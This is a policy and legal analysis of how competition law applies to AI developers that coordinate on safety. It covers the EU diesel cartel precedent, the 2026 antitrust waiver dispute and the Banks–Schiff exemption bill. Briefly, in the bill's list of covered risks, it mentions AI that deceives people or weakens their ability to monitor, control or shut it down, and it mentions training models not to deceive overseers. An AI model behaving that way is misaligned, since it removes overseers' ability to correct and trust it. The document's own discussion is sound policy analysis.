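A licence for one safety technique raises few concerns if the licensee stays free to develop its own. A cross-licence carries more risk if the two companies also promise not to look for better techniques, or agree on what they will pay outsiders. Agreeing on payments to outsiders was among the charges in the 1969 case against American carmakers.

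A company that decides independently to publish its research takes the least risk under competition law, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. Competition authorities could investigate if several developers agreed to withhold a type of research, or announced future release dates to signal their plans to one another.

A full merger would attract the most scrutiny. American law prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and antitrust agencies measure concentration with an index that sums the squares of each company's market share. If companies with 30% and 25% of a market merged, the index would rise by 55² − 30² − 25² = 1,500. Under merger guidelines adopted in 2023, the agencies presume harm when a merged company has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100. The companies could try to rebut this presumption with evidence of safety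 benefits, but they would have to explain why a narrower research venture couldn't produce the same benefits.

A jointly owned company can also need merger clearance. In the European Union, this applies mainly to joint ventures that operate as independent businesses. A laboratory that works only for its two parent companies usually doesn't operate that way, so the ordinary competition rules on agreements between companies would apply to it.

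### The German carmakers' diesel agreement

In July 2021 the European Commission decided that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had broken competition law by agreeing to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based entirely on a restriction of technical development, with no price-fixing or division of markets.

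The cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014, the companies' engineers met regularly to discuss the technology. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each company then knew that its rivals would not try to win customers with cleaner cars than the law required.

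The Commission objected to only some of the engineers' work. It told the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue tank's filler neck, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose. These projects made the technology cheaper or easier to use without limiting how well any company could clean its cars' exhaust.

In safety research, a common format for test results closely resembles the standard filler neck, and a jointly built tool for detecting deception resembles the dosing software. Developers would repeat the unlawful conduct if they agreed that a model needs to pass only the shared test and that nobody will advertise, or aim for, a lower rate of deception than the test allows. They could do this without a formal promise, because if each developer told the others how much testing its next model would get, all of them could do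 less without the risk of losing an advantage to a competitor that tests more.

A venture can reduce this risk by treating its standards as minimums. Each parent company should be free to exceed them, publish better results and develop competing techniques. Staff working on shared tests should not discuss the parents' product plans.

### Sharing a technique and agreeing on pace

Developers can share safety techniques without agreeing on how fast to develop models or when to release them. The distinction matters because an agreement to delay a product limits what customers can buy, even if the companies have good reasons for the delay.

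American courts are wary of safety as a defence for agreements that limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price before a client chose an engineer, arguing that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason doesn't let companies justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous.

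Developers might do better by arguing that a limit on release is a necessary part of a useful collaboration. Courts apply the rule of reason to restrictions that a legitimate venture reasonably needs. A venture could withhold new techniques from any parent company that skipped the agreed tests, and argue that it needed this condition to prevent risk compensation. The argument would be much weaker if the agreement set release dates for every model, including those that use nothing from the venture.

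| Agreement | Competition risk |
|---|---|
| Share a method of training models not to deceive | Low |
| Run the same test and publish the results | Low |
| Withhold new techniques from a partner that skips agreed tests | Uncertain |
| Tell each other when the next model will be released | High |
| Delay all new models by six months | Very high |

The parents can avoid most of the risk by deciding on releases separately. But they then lose the most direct remedy for risk compensation.

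### The waiver dispute

In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety without facing accusations of collusion. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* relays a report by The Hill that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers. OpenAI held that developers don't need a waiver to cooperate on safety. Its record partly supports this, because it had tested Anthropic's models and joined the talks on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without one.

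The talks with the government apparently covered more than a narrow waiver. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Mondaq reports that Ferguson objected, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He was concerned that the leading companies could use the combination to keep competitors out. His predecessor at the FTC, Lina Khan, argued that existing law already covers dangerous, unvetted or defective products and makes no exception for AI.

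Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said companies can make safe products without coordinating. He added that they need no exemption for legitimate safety and security work, because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thought existing law was sufficient. He offered to meet any developer with a specific concern and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance.

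Tim Schnabel, the president of the Law Reform Institute, and the law professor Dan Crane argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) that Congress should pass a narrow statute to make sure antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate work on AI security risks. They worry that uncertainty about the law can stop companies from cooperating even when a court would eventually rule in their favour. Bloomberg reported that this uncertainty had already limited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told each other about the copying of their models.

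*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. It instead proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington has leaders who will take charge of the problem.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. They were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is much harder to defend than joint research. The most common answer was that existing law is good enough but guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, worried that relying on existing principles could encourage agencies to trade off competition against safety. The same expert preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can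 change guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute. At least one expert would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of agreement in mind. Kanter's and Woodward's assurances are convincing for joint tests and shared techniques, and the 1984 Act already limits the damages for notified research. The assurances are less convincing for a coordinated slowdown, where the developers' fear of liability is reasonable. They also don't bind private plaintiffs. A start-up that lost business because of a joint safety standard could sue even if the Justice Department approved of the standard.

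### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, mainly to help American companies resist espionage and distillation by foreign competitors. Banks argued in his announcement that companies may already share information about cyber threats but have no comparable legal framework for risks specific to AI (reproduced in Capitol Releases, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). Schiff's office listed Google as an endorser of the bill, but not Anthropic or OpenAI (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

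The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create two exemptions from antitrust law. One would let companies exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. The other would let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce those risks.

The covered risks are:

- theft, copying or use of AI by certain foreign countries in a way that seriously threatens national security;
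- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, including by deceiving them;
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- weak security that would allow any of these or would benefit one of the foreign countries.

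The first exemption could cover much of a safety venture's work. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, and the permitted purposes include evaluating, testing and mitigating a risk, so two developers could probably share a method of training models not to deceive their overseers. Research on flattery, privacy or ordinary mistakes would usually fall outside the exemption because it doesn't concern a covered risk.

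Developers would struggle to meet two of the bill's conditions for techniques that also make a model more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, companies must act exclusively for a security purpose, which the bill defines as having no more than an insubstantial part of the action serve other purposes. Second, a company that receives information must have reasonable internal controls to limit the use of that information for anything else.

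Companies that were sued would also have to show that they had, more likely than not, acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. A venture that showed this would pay nothing, whereas a venture notified under the 1984 Act can still lose and owe actual damages. But the 1984 Act has no exclusive-purpose test, so it would better suit a venture with mixed aims. The bill would not prevent developers from using both laws.

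Before agreeing on a delay, companies would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need permission or have to wait for a reply. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes advance notice as a requirement for any coordinated action, but the bill itself requires it only for agreements to delay or limit AI, so a venture that only exchanged techniques would not have to give notice.

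The bill bars companies from using the information-sharing exemption for price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanging prices and costs. It has no such list for delays, where the main protection against abuse is the exclusive-purpose test. The attorney general could also seek a court order to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a slowdown by American developers would let a Chinese competitor take the lead with a more dangerous model.

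Much of the opposition stems from the second exemption. A law with only the first would have little to do with slowing the industry down. The sponsors put both in one bill, which tied research sharing to the more disputed question of how fast the industry should move.

### The bill and the defence bill

The sponsors first tried to attach the proposal to the defence policy bill that Congress passes almost every year. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered a version to the House, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have required companies to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department before a delay, and either agency could have asked a court to stop them. The July bill dropped the FTC from both roles.

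The July bill also gave companies more freedom to coordinate. The June version let them exchange information and assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay. The Senate amendment that Schiff and Banks filed on 13 July 2026, printed in that day's Congressional Record, used much the same wording. Ten days later, their separate bill expressly let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" for that purpose.

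Neither attempt is known to have put the exemption into law. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Latta helped introduce a separate House bill the next day, which suggests the defence bill did not include his amendment. In the Senate, the amendment was only filed for possible later debate, and a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed on 14 July by 50 to 46.

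Gold reported in September 2026 that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence legislation earlier that year (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but it is unclear whether this agreement lasted. The separate Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee (WTFVote, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026).

Congress had not finished the defence bill by the start of December. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that lawmakers hoped to pass it by the end of the year, but public debate had shifted to restricting sales of advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes support from both parties for adding such restrictions. Negotiators could still include the antitrust exemption in the final text,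 though there was little public sign that they would.

If they leave it out and Congress doesn't pass S. 5105 separately, the bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Schiff's party will then control both chambers. George Whitesides, one of the House sponsors, also co-chairs a new bipartisan group of House members who plan to write AI safety bills, so the proposal could return. Until then, developers that want to pool safety research can notify a venture under the 1984 Act and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter.
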